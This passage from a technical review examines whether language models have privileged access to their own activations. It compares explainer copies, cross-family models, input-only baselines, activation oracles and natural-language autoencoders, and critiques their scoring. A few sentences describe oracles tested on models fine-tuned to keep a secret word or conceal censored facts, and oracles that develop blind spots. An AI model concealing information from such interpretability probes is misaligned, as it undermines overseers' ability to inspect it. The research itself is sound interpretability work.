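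One could test this more directly by applying the same random rotation to every vector before inserting it into the copy, so that the copy, like Qwen, had to learn a translation. If the copy's lead then disappeared, format would explain it. If some of the lead remained, the claim of privileged access would have better support than it has now.

### When a variant explains the target better

When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma explained it better than the copy did, scoring 57.1 to the copy's 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the better of the two nearest-neighbour lookups, which scored 33.1. These scores are the judge's ratings, the only measure Li and colleagues used for this target.

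The chat version beat the copy by almost 14 points, a larger margin than the copy's nine points over Llama. Li and colleagues think instruction tuning gave the model abilities that mattered more than a slight loss of similarity. The effect is inconsistent, because Llama's chat version only matched the copy in the judge's ratings and fell two or three points short on simulator scores.

After this result, the practical claim should be that a developer should start from a model in the target's family, but perhaps not from the target itself. The hypothesis as first stated fails for Gemma, since a different model, the chat version, explained the target better than the target's copy did. Someone who believes in self-access could answer that the chat version inherits Gemma's access and is just better at writing descriptions. We can't tell from the scores whether this is right, because a high rating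 requires both interpreting the vector and describing it in words the judge will accept.

### Does similarity explain privileged access away?

Li and colleagues present their two measurements as a way to quantify privileged access, and they don't regard similarity as a rival explanation. On this view, access comes in degrees. A copy has the most, Llama-3-8B has almost as much, and Qwen has little. This view fits Binder and colleagues' definition, which leaves open where a model's advantage comes from.

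The copy needed far fewer labelled features than Qwen did, which saves a developer compute whether the reason is self-access or a shared format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers who build explainer models typically start from a copy of the target because this usually works better. The survey infers that the target already encodes much of what is needed to interpret its activations, so fine-tuning brings out an existing ability. Singh and colleagues are more cautious about fine-tuning in general, since it might install a mechanism specific to the task. The survey concludes only that privileged access is "possible" for certain tasks, not that it is universal or reliable.

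The two sides agree on most of the facts about feature descriptions, and part of their dispute is about what to call those facts. The rest is about whether a model has any source of information about itself beyond reading vectors in a familiar format. Nobody has tested this with questions that contain no vector, where the advantage should disappear unless the model has such a source.

The patching results suggest that format doesn't fully explain the advantage. When Li and colleagues trained the copy of Qwen without the inserted vector, it still gave exactly the right answer in 59.9% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama with the vector. The copy of Llama scored 45.2% without the vector, compared with 41.7% for Qwen with it. Each copy kept more than half of its lead over the other model even with no activation to read.

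That doesn't establish self-access either. The patching questions are about facts, such as which country has Rome as its capital, and a copy of the target starts with the target's factual knowledge and errors. Two models can be similar in what they have learned as well as in how their activations represent it, and a translation layer for activations would only address differences in representation.

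### Working through the hint results

The hint setting involves no vectors at all, so the objection about format doesn't apply to it directly. Li and colleagues have published two sets of results for it. In an earlier version of their study, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama's own copy did, and they concluded that privileged access requires a certain capacity. In the revision of February 2026, the copy is the better explainer for both targets, and they conclude that "Privileged access holds across tasks." These are the exact-match scores:

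| Explainer | Llama as target, earlier | Qwen as target, earlier | Llama as target, revised | Qwen as target, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2 | 14.6 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 62.7 | 56.7 | 83.4 |

It isn't clear what caused the change. The revision lists a different hint for Llama, which presents the suggested letter as the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". But it gives the same number of changed answers as before, 518 of 1,395 in the test set, which would be unlikely if the hint had been different. Qwen's hint stayed the same, but Llama's score for explaining Qwen still rose from 14.6 to 58.1, so something other than the wording of a hint must have changed.

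The privileged access hypothesis is about how different explainers perform on the same target. On that comparison, it fails for Llama in the earlier version and holds for both targets in the revision. Li and colleagues defended the earlier result by comparing the same explainer's performance on different targets. This removes differences in the explainers' ability, but the two targets had different questions to answer. Removing the hint changed a much larger share of Qwen's answers than of Llama's, so an explainer might do better on one set because that set is easier.

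A calculation that uses all four scores can deal with both problems. Suppose that the score of explainer $E$ on target $T$ is the sum of an average $\mu$, the explainer's general ability $a_E$, the ease of the target's questions $b_T$, and a bonus $\delta_T$ that applies only when the two are the same model:

$$s(E, T) = \mu + a_E + b_T + \delta_T\,[E = T]$$

Write L for Llama and Q for Qwen. Adding the two self-explanation scores and subtracting the other two leaves only the bonuses, a quantity that statisticians call the interaction:

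$$\delta_L + \delta_Q = \big(s(L,L) + s(Q,Q)\big) - \big(s(L,Q) + s(Q,L)\big)$$

The total bonus is (18.2 + 62.7) − (14.6 + 33.1) = 33.2 for the earlier scores and (63.8 + 83.4) − (58.1 + 56.7) = 32.4 for the revised ones. That averages about 16 points per model in both versions, even though a different model explains Llama better in each. We can't tell from the four scores how the total divides between the two models.

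Qwen's greater ability cancels out because Qwen appears once on each side of the subtraction. Differences in how easy the question sets are, including those caused by the hint's wording and the share of changed answers, also cancel out if they raise or lower both explainers' scores by the same number of points.

That condition is doubtful in the earlier version, because Llama named the right letter about as often as random guessing would, whichever target it was explaining. An explainer close to guessing gets similar scores on easy and hard questions, so its scores can't show how much easier Qwen's set was. Of the 33.2 points, 29.6 come from Qwen doing better on its own set than on Llama's, and some of that may be because its own questions were easier. The revised figure is more trustworthy because Llama's scores there are well above chance.

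Even then, skill and ease might multiply instead of adding up. Suppose Llama's skill is 0.4 and Qwen's is 0.8, and the ease of their question sets is 0.5 and 1. Llama would then score 20 points for explaining itself and 40 for explaining Qwen, while Qwen would score 40 for explaining Llama and 80 for explaining itself. The interaction is 20, although neither explainer has any special connection to its target. But in this example, Qwen explains both targets better than Llama does, and both explainers do better on Qwen's questions. The revised scores show neither pattern, so simple multiplication can't account for them.

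In the patching results, each target's copy explains it best, but Llama scores higher on Qwen (54.1) than on itself (48.6), presumably because Qwen's questions were easier. Comparing one explainer's scores across targets supported the hypothesis in the earlier hint results, but Llama's scores would count against it here. The interaction is still positive, at (48.6 + 64.0) − (54.1 + 41.7) = 16.8.

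The subtraction cannot remove other links between a particular explainer and a particular target. If Llama and Qwen answer different questions correctly, each can predict its own unhinted answers by working out what it would choose, but will often be wrong about the other's. The hints could have a similar effect, because the researchers chose each wording for its influence on one target, and a model that reacts to the wording as the target does can more easily predict the result. Binder and colleagues count this kind of self-simulation as a possible form of introspection, but a closely related model that gives the same answers could predict the target equally well by working out its own.

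Li and colleagues trained only Llama and Qwen as explainers for the hint and patching tasks, so neither task has an equivalent of the Llama-3-8B comparison. Work on explanations that models give in words without this kind of training has the same gap. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from stronger models did, but the stronger models all came from different families. Karvonen and colleagues found that neither Llama nor Qwen had an advantage in explaining itself when both were trained to predict the effects of a broader range of changes to prompts.

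## What do the explanation scores measure?

When a copy of the target outscores Qwen, its explanations are closer to the answers that Li and colleagues treat as correct. Whether they are also more faithful depends on where those answers come from. In the patching and hint tasks, each answer records the result of an experiment on the target, so it is true but covers only that experiment. In the feature task, each answer is a description that a language model wrote after reading some examples, so it may be wrong. An explainer that matched every answer would reproduce any mistakes in them, and its explanations would give us no information about what the procedures did not test.

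### One feature, from examples to score

One feature in the study activates on phrases such as "rather than..." and "not...". The labelling model generated the label "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes" from the texts that activate the feature most. Perhaps most of those texts were technical, and the label describes their topic instead of the words that activated the feature.

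The trained explainer received the feature's numbers but none of the texts. It described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". This description is right, but the judge scored it 0 out of 100 because it compares descriptions only with the label.

The error here came from the label, but errors can also occur when the explainer describes the vector incorrectly or the judge compares the two descriptions incorrectly. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored 0 and attributed only about 27% to mistakes by the explainer, 43.5% to ambiguous or incorrect labels, 11% to the judge and 18% to features with sparse activity.

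These percentages apply only to the lowest scores. The judge gives full marks to an explainer that repeats a wrong label, so such cases don't appear in an analysis of zeros. Some undeserved high scores may therefore offset the undeserved low ones.

To validate the judge, Li and colleagues asked a person to compare 100 pairs of test cases, each consisting of a label and the explainer's description. The person chose the better description or called the pair a tie. The judge's ratings agreed with the person's choice in 64 pairs and favored the opposite description in 3. In the other 33, one rated the pair a tie and the other had a preference. Giving partial credit for near-agreement raises the figure to 81.25%. This is reasonable evidence that the judge compares descriptions much as a person would, although it comes from a single annotator. It is not evidence that the labels are right, since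 in the "rather than" case a careful person would also have found that the description did not match the label.

### What the simulator score rewards

The simulator score avoids this problem because it compares a description with the feature's actual activity. For a description $y$ of a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

$$\text{sim}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a_v(x,\ell,t),\ \hat a(x,t,y)\big)\big], \qquad a_v(x,\ell,t) = \langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle$$

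Here $a_v$ is the actual activity on token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a$ is the activity that the simulator predicts given $y$. The formula correlates the two across the tokens of each text, then averages the correlations over texts.

Suppose the text is "use recursion rather than loops" and the feature's activity on the five words is 0, 0, 4, 2, 0. A simulator given the explainer's description might predict 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which has a correlation of 0.92 with the feature's activity. Given the official label, it might predict 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, because "recursion" and "loops" are the technical terms, and the correlation would be −0.61. Doubling every prediction would change neither result, because correlation depends on the pattern of the numbers, not their size.

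By this measure, the copy of Llama scored 45.1 on held-out features and Neuronpedia's labels scored 43.3. Li and colleagues formally define the correct description as the one that maximises the simulator score. No explainer could outscore labels that met this definition, so Neuronpedia's labels do not meet it. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B also outscored those labels, so doing so does not require privileged access to one's own computations.

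A high simulator score means that a description predicts when a feature is active. The score does not measure the feature's effect on the rest of the computation. A feature that is active on "rather than" might lead the model to expect a contrasting word, or it might have almost no effect on the output, and the same description would score equally well in both cases. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls this kind of scoring "entirely correlational" for that reason. Some researchers add a second score for effects. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, the experimenters amplify a feature while the model writes, amplify a random feature as a control, and test whether a judge can match the description to the resulting text. Li and colleagues' scores for feature descriptions do not include a test of effects.

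A simulator score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the examples that Neuronpedia stores for features of GPT-2, a small older model. Each example is 17 tokens long, and the feature usually peaks on the middle token. A rule that always predicts activity on that token, without reading any description, reached an average correlation of 0.732. When Chen removed this cue by cutting texts at random points, a commercial model acting as simulator reached 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore carry information, but a correlation alone does not show how much. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a related problem with explanations of a model's decisions, where the simulator often solves the task itself and the explanation changes its predictions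 only slightly.

Chen did not test the scores that Li and colleagues used, and found no proof that published rankings are wrong. A shortcut available to every explainer would raise all their scores, so the difference between two explainers' scores is more informative than the score of 45 alone. Scoring shuffled descriptions would show how much of the 45 depends on reading the description, but the study has no such control.

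### Do the scores understate the explainer?

Li and colleagues infer from their error analysis that automatic scores may underestimate how good the explainer is. The "rather than" feature supports this, since a correct description received nothing. But the same analysis also supports a less flattering conclusion, which is that the scores are too coarse to settle small differences. The judge and the simulator rank the explainers differently:

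| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | Simulator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 |
| Copy of the target | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained target (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 |

The judge ranks the chat version of Llama first, but the simulator scores it below the official labels. The nearest-neighbour lookup scores 18 points higher than the untrained model with the judge but lower with the simulator. One likely reason is style. The lookup copies a label that the same kind of procedure produced, whereas the untrained model is only prompted for the meaning of a word and answers like a dictionary. The simulator isn't fully independent of the labels either, because Li and colleagues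 trained it on Neuronpedia descriptions.

Scores for single features are even less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features of two other models, varying one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew a new random sample of example texts each time, simulator scores changed so much that almost none of the variation reflected lasting differences between features. Rewording the descriptions had little effect, which suggests that the simulator responds to their meaning. Averages over many features were mostly stable, and Li and colleagues average over 1,550 features.

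The copy's lead over Qwen on full activations is far too large for noise of this kind to explain. It also doesn't depend on test labels, because full activations have none. Noise could explain differences of a point or two, including those used in sceptical arguments. Llama-3-8B's tie with the copy is evidence against a large self-advantage, but a small one could exist without showing up in these scores.

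### How the patching and hint questions were built

The answers in the other two tasks come from interventions rather than a language model's summary, so they depend on how Li and colleagues set up those interventions. In the patching task, the researchers ended each prompt with a list of five possible answers and "unknown" so that the next word would differ meaningfully between the Rome prompt and the Paris prompt. Without the list, the model might have continued both prompts with "the". The explainer can also see from the list which answers are possible, and the results apply to a model choosing from that list.

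The replacement is artificial, since neither the Rome prompt nor the Paris prompt alone produces the same averaged activation in every layer of a block. Averaging lets the researchers give the explainer a single vector. The result shows whether changing the whole block alters the answer, but not which layer mattered.

Both tasks also record only the most likely answer. If removing a hint lowers the probability of B from 90% to 51%, the answer counts as unchanged. If removing it lowers the probability from 51% to 49% and C overtakes B, the answer counts as changed, although the hint had far less influence.

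Li and colleagues balanced changed and unchanged answers in the patching data and avoided using too many examples of any one combination of token and layers. But within these combinations, the split between changed and unchanged answers is still very uneven. When the replacement was at the listed answer that belonged to the other prompt ("France" in the Rome example), Llama's answer changed in all 489 test cases. When the replacement was at one of the words "is the capital of" in the last eight layers, the answer changed in 22 of 370.

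The published counts are enough to calculate how well a very simple rule would perform. The rule uses only the block of layers and whether the token belongs to the subject, the relation, the original answer or another listed answer. For each of the 16 combinations, it predicts whichever outcome was more common in training. On Llama's test set, it would get a has-changed score of 74.1, compared with 77.5 for the trained copy and 75.1 for Qwen. This doesn't show that either explainer used such a rule, but it does show that an explainer could come close to these scores without using the inserted vector.

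In the hint task, the wording of the hint differs between target models, and each model's labels describe its response to one particular hint. A model that ignores "Hint: B" might still follow a professor's opinion, so an explainer trained on responses to the first hint could be wrong about the second.

The three scores require different knowledge, so the choice of score matters here too. Has-changed is closest to the question of whether the hint influenced the answer. Content match only requires the explainer to name the target's answer to the plain question, which it could do by knowing the subject and the target's usual mistakes. In the earlier version of the hint results, training raised Llama's has-changed score for explaining itself but lowered its content match and exact match, so whether the trained copy explains Llama better than the untrained model depends on the score. In the patching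 results, the ranking is the same on all three scores, and only the size of the leads varies.

### An adapter that outperforms its training labels

Better evidence that an explainer can improve on faulty labels comes from *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026). Their adapter, the only part that they trained, transforms each vector $h$ before it enters the prompt:

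$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector as long as an activation, so the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 trainable numbers. Training doesn't change the model itself, so the explainer and the target stay identical and the explanations don't become out of date.

Pepper and colleagues tested descriptions by generation scoring. A model writes short conversations that fit the description, and the hit rate is the share of them that activate the feature. A wrong label can't lower the score of a correct description, because the test doesn't use the label.

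On features of Llama-3.3-70B, the simple adapter had a hit rate of 66.8% and a larger version 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the training labels. The comparison somewhat favours the adapters, because the researchers selected the best of six attempts per feature and scored it again, but the six attempts for each training label were identical. When the researchers added five rewordings of each label, the labels' hit rate rose to 60.4%, still about nine points below the larger adapter's.

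Fifty-one features shared the training label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of them, the label had a hit rate of 2%, while the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", reached 100%. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect. Other extreme cases occur but are uncommon. For 87 of 3,243 LlamaScope features, no wording of the label ever activated the feature, while at least one of the adapter's descriptions did so every time.

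An explainer can be more accurate than its training labels for the same reason that a line fitted through scattered measurements can be closer to the truth than most of the individual points. Errors that vary from one label to the next partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but the adapter would learn any errors that follow a pattern.

The adapter's advantage also varies between models and tests. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter scored 38.9%, about the same as the reworded labels at 39.1%. On LlamaScope features, the best adapter tied with the original labels in detection scoring, where a judge uses the description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

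Generation and detection scoring often favour different descriptions of the same feature. For one feature, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" scored 0.86 out of 1 for detection, but text generated from it never activated the feature, while text generated from "Windows operating system release history and timeline" activated it every time, but the description scored 0 for detection. This is one of the most extreme disagreements in the study, but *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also notes that generation tests penalise descriptions that are too broad and detection tests penalise those that are too narrow. An explainer's rank can therefore depend on how specific its descriptions are.

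The explanations may also match the labels more closely for reasons that have little to do with the particular feature. About 85% of the adapter's improvement in loss on held-out features came from $b$, which is the same for every vector. When the researchers inserted a vector of zeros, the adapter trained on LlamaScope produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", which reads like an ordinary label even though there was no feature to describe. The hit rates are stronger evidence, because such a generic phrase would seldom activate a particular feature.

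The study shows that a model with a small adapter can describe its own features better than the labels it learned from. It doesn't test whether a model has an advantage in explaining its own features, because no other model had to explain the same vectors. Like the simulator score, generation scoring tests which inputs activate a feature, but not what the feature contributes to an answer.

Pepper and colleagues came closer to testing the model's reasoning by using questions with an unstated step, such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics named the unstated step in at least one description for 91.0% of 500 such questions, compared with 56.4% for the untrained method. This count is lenient because each question had 6,400 descriptions, ten for every combination of 32 layers and 20 token positions.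 Linear probes, simple mappings trained separately for each layer, found the unstated step for 85.6% of the questions.

The activations therefore often contained the missing name, and a simple external method recovered it almost as often as the model did. These results don't show whether Llama used "Plato" to reach "Athens". One way to test this would be to replace the activation for Plato with one for Aristotle and see whether the answer changes to "Stagira".

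## Can the questions be answered without reading the model's activations?

An explainer may correctly answer a question about an activation without using the activation. In one common test, a target model reads the fragment "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic". The explainer receives the resulting activations and must say which country the dish comes from. If it answers "Spain", it may have found Spain in the activations, but anyone who had read the fragment could have given the same answer.

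To see how serious this problem is, researchers can compare the explainer with an input-only baseline, a predictor that sees the text given to the target but none of the target's activations. If the baseline scores as well as the explainer, the explainer may still have used information from inside the target, but the test doesn't show that it did. If the explainer scores clearly higher, it probably got something from the activations, provided that both predictors had the same training on the task.

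### Six tests that a reader of the text can pass

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this baseline on tests that earlier researchers had used to evaluate explainers. Their group is separate from that of Belinda Li, who led the feature, patching and hint experiments. They call information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

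They examined two methods. With Patchscopes, the experimenter inserts the activation at the last token of the text into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", which the explainer completes. This needs no training if the explainer and the target are the same model. With latent interpretation tuning, the experimenter first fine-tunes the explainer on questions and answers about activations, then inserts the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

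The six tests ask for a country's currency, the country a food comes from, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation a star belongs to. An output counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in its first 20 tokens. Patchscopes had many more chances than the tuned explainer, because the researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the explainer in turn and accepted the right answer from any of them. For the baseline, the same model read the original text followed by the question, with no activations inserted and no extra training. The average scores were:

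| Target and explainer | Tuned explainer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On Llama, the tuned explainer and the text-only model had equal averages but differed on individual topics. The tuned explainer did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), but worse on foods (0.45 against 0.58). It may have done better without reading anything extra, because its training had taught it to answer briefly, while the text-only model sometimes used up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer. The Patchscopes scores are less dependable, since the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same evaluation in a different order, though 0.49 is still well below the text-only score.

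The text-only model is a copy of Llama, so when it reads the text it computes much the same activations for itself. These questions therefore can't distinguish an explainer that reads activations from one that works from the text, and the tie doesn't show that the tuned explainer ignored the activations it received. Millicent Li and colleagues conclude that such tests can show whether the target has lost information about its input during processing, but not whether it has added any knowledge of its own.

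### Recovering the text from the activations

Hiding the text from the explainer doesn't solve the problem, because it might reconstruct the text from the activations and use that to answer the questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and notes that it makes explainers hard to evaluate.

To find out how much text the activations preserve, Millicent Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct passages from Llama's activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from the web. With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely two texts match. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. These reconstructions usually kept the structure of the sentence but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005"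 became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

The researchers then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the questions from the six tests. It averaged 0.64 with texts reconstructed from all the activations, the same as the tuned explainer, and about 0.3 at best with texts reconstructed from a single activation. Patchscopes had scored 0.38 with its many attempts, but it averaged about 0.1 when limited to one layer and one insertion point.

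An explainer could therefore reach these scores by text inversion alone. The experiment doesn't show that any explainer does so, because the researchers trained the reconstructing models for that purpose.

### When the explainer and the target know different things

A more informative test uses questions about facts that the target learned in training but the prompt doesn't contain. Millicent Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned a target on biographies of them and interviews with them. They then gave the target a prompt that named one of these people but none of the person's attributes. The explainer, which had not been trained on the biographies, had to identify the attributes from the target's activations.

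The researchers made three versions. In the first, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, they shuffled the attributes, and Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and attributes are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball. These are the scores for Llama, averaged over the six attributes:

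| Method | Attributes suit the name | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuned explainer | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Text only | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The tuned explainer named the right country 72% of the time when it could be guessed from the name and 3% of the time after the shuffle. Its answers about the shuffled target matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, even though that target had never learned the originals, so the explainer was apparently guessing from the name. Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled version, mainly on sports and board games. The researchers suspect this was luck, since there are few popular sports and Patchscopes had many attempts. The made-up version is very demanding because the explainer had never seen words such as "Zephyrball" and would have had to spell them out from the activations.

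In two further experiments, the researchers also trained the explainer on the made-up facts. They used a new set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. In one experiment the target had been trained on the same facts, and in the other it was an ordinary Llama that had not.

| Who knows the made-up facts | Tuned explainer | Patchscopes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target only (earlier set of people) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
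| Target and explainer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Explainer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The explainers scored slightly higher when the target model had not learned the facts than when it had. Millicent Li and colleagues argue that a faithful explainer should have scored zero when the target had not learned them. That is a little too strict, since an explainer that has learned the ten possible countries will sometimes guess the right one. But guessing doesn't explain the result, because a faithful explainer should still have scored higher when the target had learned the facts.

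A defender of these methods could reply that the activations may have contained little to read. A model that has learned someone's favourite food might retrieve it only when a question calls for it, leaving hardly any trace of it in the activations for the name alone. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict each attribute from the target's activations. On people outside its training data, the probe averaged 0.25, about the same as the tuned explainer. The explainers clearly failed to follow the target's knowledge, but the experiment is weaker evidence about how they would do with information that the activations plainly contain.

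### How much does the patching explainer need the vector?

The same question applies to the patching task that Belinda Li and colleagues used, because the explainer receives the prompt, the layers and the token as well as the replacement vector. These are the exact-match scores with and without the vector:

| Target | Copy, with vector | Copy, without vector | Other model, with vector | Other model, without vector |
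|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 | not reported |

Each copy kept about 93% of its score without the vector, so most of what it gets right must come from the rest of the question.

The replacement left the answer unchanged in 49% of Llama's test cases. To get these cases right, the explainer has to know Llama's original answer and predict that the replacement won't change it. A copy of Llama shares its knowledge and errors, so it is well placed to know the original answer. It can often tell from the replacement's position whether the answer will change. Llama's copy still scored 73.9 on has-changed without the vector, compared with 77.5 with it.

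The vector does help a little, but we can't tell how much it contributes to the copies' leads without the scores in the last column. Write $s_C$ and $s_O$ for the scores of the copy and the other model, with a superscript $v$ if they have the vector and $0$ if they don't. The part of the lead that comes from making better use of the vector is

$$\big(s_C^{v} - s_C^{0}\big) - \big(s_O^{v} - s_O^{0}\big)$$

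When Qwen is the target, its copy gains 4.1 points from the vector (the first bracket) and leads Llama by 9.9 points. If Llama also gained 4.1 points, and so would score 50.0 without the vector, the copy's whole lead would come from the text. If Llama gained nothing, better use of the vector would account for 4.1 points of the lead. When Llama is the target, the equivalent maximum is 3.4 of 6.9 points. Better use of the vector could account for half or more of either lead only if the vector lowered the other model's score.

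The part of the copy's lead that comes from the text could still involve self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues accept as introspection. But self-simulation would help the copy predict what the target would say, whereas the patching task was meant to test whether the copy understands the target's internal computation.

This objection does not apply to the feature-description task, which supplies a vector and no text, so an explainer without the vector could not tell one feature in a layer from another. Text inversion is not a concern for these features either, because a feature doesn't come from any single passage. It may be a concern for full activations. Each one comes from a particular token in a web text, and an explainer could recover that token and a few of its neighbours, describe them, and perhaps get a good simulator score. Belinda Li and colleagues found the copy's largest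 lead over Qwen on these vectors. Both explainers received the same vectors, so text inversion would not make the lead disappear, but the copy might lead because it is better at recovering text from Llama's activations.

### Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders

An activation oracle is an explainer that takes activations and any question about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several target models on about a million examples. Some asked about instructions that the target had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and many asked for the words just before or after the activation. They then used the oracles on fine-tuned versions of the targets, including models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. They report that the oracles often guess wrongly. The oracles also tend to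 answer even when their confidence is low, because training did not teach them to express uncertainty. In a summary of the work, Anthropic adds that an oracle may draw conclusions that the target never drew. For instance, the target may have registered several clues that a user is Irish without reaching that conclusion, and the oracle might reach it instead. Anthropic warns that, in the worst case, oracles "might confabulate plausible guesses".

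Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the test with shuffled attributes. The oracles for three open models reached about 14%, compared with about 5% for the untrained models. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the amount of training made no clear difference for that model. The oracles had not seen the biographies and the prompts contained only names, so the oracles could not have recovered the answers by text inversion. Some of the improvement might come from better guesses about what people tend to like. The researchers also caution against expecting high scores, because the fine-tuned targets may not have stored the facts in a form that is easy to read. The targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, but fell to nearly chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

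Other researchers have had less success with the publicly released oracles for Qwen3. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports results at or near chance on three tasks that text inversion cannot solve. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the target had written any of it, and it produced the same few numbers whatever the sum was. The oracles did better at detecting slight alterations to the target's activations before the effects showed in its text. The blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes one of these oracles bringing up the letters of BANANA while the target was working on an unrelated problem about arranging plates. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered more readily without activations than with them. It had started as a copy of Qwen, so it already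 contained the censored facts. The researchers recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

Further training on the target's activations doesn't reliably solve this. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after training on the activations of a secret-keeping model.

Natural-language autoencoders need neither questions nor labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the target. One, the verbalizer $V$, writes a description of an activation $h$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Training minimizes the error $\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$, and the finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.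 The descriptions still make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly level throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true than isolated ones. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was representing beyond it.

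Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given only the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of how informative the descriptions are. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which aims to reduce invented content, also scores explainers' answers against the source text, so its scores measure fidelity to the input.

Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". A human reader could have guessed that rhyme, so the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to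 the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model switched to a rhyme that fitted the edit, usually "mouse" or "house". As they acknowledge, the added vector might simply have made "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

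Another approach is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with three models fine-tuned to conceal different words. All three read the same user message, and a verbalizer trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each. Text inversion would have given the same answer for all three.

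## Does another model trained on the same data explain just as well?

An explainer may answer new questions correctly only because it learned from its training examples how the target tends to behave, which any capable model could learn too. To test whether a copy of the target has information about itself that the examples don't contain, researchers train a different model, called the cross-trained control, on the same examples and test both models on the same new questions. If the copy does better, the examples alone can't explain its lead.

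Researchers have to run the comparison in both directions. If Llama explains its own computations better than Qwen explains them, Llama may just be better at explaining models. If Qwen also explains its own computations better than Llama does, general ability can't account for both results. Even then, a model's advantage in explaining a copy of itself may come from sharing the copy's knowledge, mistakes and activation format rather than from privileged access. A tie is also hard to interpret, because the questions may have been too easy or too hard to reveal a real advantage.

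### Predicting one's own short answers

Binder and colleagues designed the version of this test that later researchers have followed. Each question includes a prompt and asks for one property of the answer the target would give. For example, a question might ask for the second character of the target's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the target would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions ask whether the target would continue a series with an odd or an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

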